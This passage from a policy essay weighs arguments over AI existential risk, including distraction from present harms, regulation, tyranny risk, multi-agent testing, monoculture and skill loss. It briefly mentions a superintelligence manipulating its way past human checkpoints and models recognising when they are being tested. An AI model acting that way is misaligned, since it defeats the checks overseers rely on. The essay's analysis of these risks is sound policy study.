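A more common complaint is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to them, critics believe that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they ask to regulate themselves, and allows companies and politicians to focus on future systems instead of present ones.

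Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these effects. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives in dangerous industries such as tobacco have usually played down risks, and a company that exaggerated its risks would invite regulation. California's governor signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophes.

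This evidence shows that present harms still received attention, but it doesn't rule out that they would otherwise have received more. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might do little to prevent an existential catastrophe.

The argument that existential risk distracts from present harms is much weaker when applied to the combined effect of many AI systems, because most of the harms that might accumulate are already happening. Reducing disinformation or securing household devices helps people now and also makes a collapse less likely. But calling the combined effect existential could still distort priorities. A faulty program that wrongly accuses ten thousand poor families of benefit fraud doesn't threaten anyone's survival, so a government that ranked harms by their contribution to the collapse of civilisation would give those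 families very low priority.

Critics also argue that ordinary regulation would reduce the danger just as well. In one version of this argument, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as greed and carelessness, which we already have good reasons to restrain. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers who work separately might each act reasonably and still create a serious danger together. Calling this a collective failing would make every technological disaster a human failing, and the advice to reduce human failings would then be too broad to act on.

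The critics have a stronger case here than they do about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues warn that humanity may get only one chance to respond to a superintelligent machine. People usually get several chances to respond to harms from many ordinary systems, because outages and scandals reveal the problem while regulators can still act. Ordinary regulation should therefore handle a large part of the danger. It is most likely to fail where each regulator sees only a small share of the harm and nobody adds up the shares.

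A related argument is that people will pass many checkpoints at which they can turn back, such as when they let AI run the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues counter that a superintelligence could manipulate its way past the later checkpoints. Office software won't do that, but millions of separate purchases could fully automate the economy without anyone voting on it. People would then have to create the checkpoint deliberately.

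The most serious objection is that fear of an existential catastrophe could justify dangerous concentrations of power. Suppose the combined effect carries a 2% risk, and a world agency with authority over all AI would halve it but have a 1.5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The total risk is then about 2.5%, higher than without the agency. These numbers are invented, but the concern isn't far-fetched. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The new governments would inherit any emergency powers their predecessors had been given.

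This objection counts against only some remedies. Manual controls, independent courts and a choice of suppliers all spread power, so someone who feared both tyranny and the combined effect of AI systems could consistently support them.

### What each answer would change

Even if governments treated AI as an existential concern, their policies would depend on which danger worried them more. A government that feared a single uncontrollable machine might want only two or three AI companies, under close supervision, while one that feared a monoculture would want many.

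The two views differ mainly in the scale of testing for groups of agents. Under ordinary product regulation, a company would test its purchasing agents with one another and with the agents they were likely to deal with, and pay for any damage its agents did. Someone with existential concerns would also want tests of large, mixed populations of agents from competing companies, before those agents became common and whenever they changed. These tests would be expensive, and rivals would have to give testers access to their systems. The tests also wouldn't be enough, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues report. They discuss monitoring how deployed agents interact with tools and one another as a further safeguard.

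A hospital that treats failure as an ordinary business risk will pay for a second supplier only if an outage would cost it more than the backup does. It has no financial reason to care that neighbouring hospitals use the same software and will need its spare beds if that software fails. Ordinary regulation could deal with this by requiring backups in each region. Treating the risk as existential might justify a stricter rule, such as limiting the share of a country's water companies that can run on one model. But extra suppliers may have less money to spend on safety, and they add little protection if all their products react to the same warning in the same way, so regulators would also need to check that the products behave differently.

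Monitoring across sectors most directly raises the question of how much power a monitor should have. Hospital and banking regulators already collect reports about their own industries. To notice that the same agent was causing small problems in both, they would need to share those reports, which requires a common format and a few analysts but no new authority. A body that could inspect every AI system and order any of them to stop would respond faster, but it would be far more dangerous if misused. Treating the risk as existential makes such a body more tempting, while the objection that it could lead to tyranny is a reason to try sharing reports first.

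Limits on delegating work to AI would divide people most, because they can mean refusing help that works. Suppose AI assistance finds fifty extra cancers a year at one hospital. Banning it to preserve doctors' skills would mean missing all fifty. If doctors instead read a tenth of the scans unaided to stay in practice, they would miss about five, and a second reading with AI could find most of those. The skills do need protecting. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which, after several months of using AI, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

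Someone concerned only with ordinary harm would protect such skills where losing them would endanger patients. Someone with existential concerns would also worry about how much skill is lost overall, and might keep people in charge of courts, armies and power stations even if AI did each job slightly better. Bengio and colleagues say the danger of deploying an AI depends on how critical the system around it is, what it has access to and what it has permission to do. Rules based on these factors would restrict an agent that can open a water company's valves, but not one that only drafts its letters.

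### Measures both sides could support

People who disagree about the probability can still agree on measures that would be worth taking for ordinary disasters alone. The International AI Safety Report is a useful guide to these measures because its writing group included people from several sides of the debate, among them Kasirzadeh, Duvenaud, Davidson and Kapoor. It makes no specific policy recommendations, but it discusses incident reporting, stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a single research programme that covers the safety of whole systems, the effects of AI on society and the risk of losing control.

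Several inexpensive steps make sense under both views. Companies could report near misses involving AI agents as well as accidents, and keep records that let investigators reconstruct what each agent did. Operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals could practise running them without AI. Large buyers could ask suppliers which models and data centres their products depend on. These steps would be worthwhile even if AI never posed an existential risk, because they would shorten ordinary outages and make fraud easier to trace.

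For more burdensome measures, the two sides could agree in advance on what evidence would trigger them. An electricity regulator might rule that if an operator fails its manual restart drill two years in a row, it can't give AI any more control-room work until it passes. Someone who expects people to stay in control should expect operators to pass, so the rule should seem like a small burden to them. It would also give those who fear dependence on AI a checkpoint before that dependence became irreversible. The two sides would still have to agree on how hard the drill should be, and on an examiner who doesn't work for the operator.
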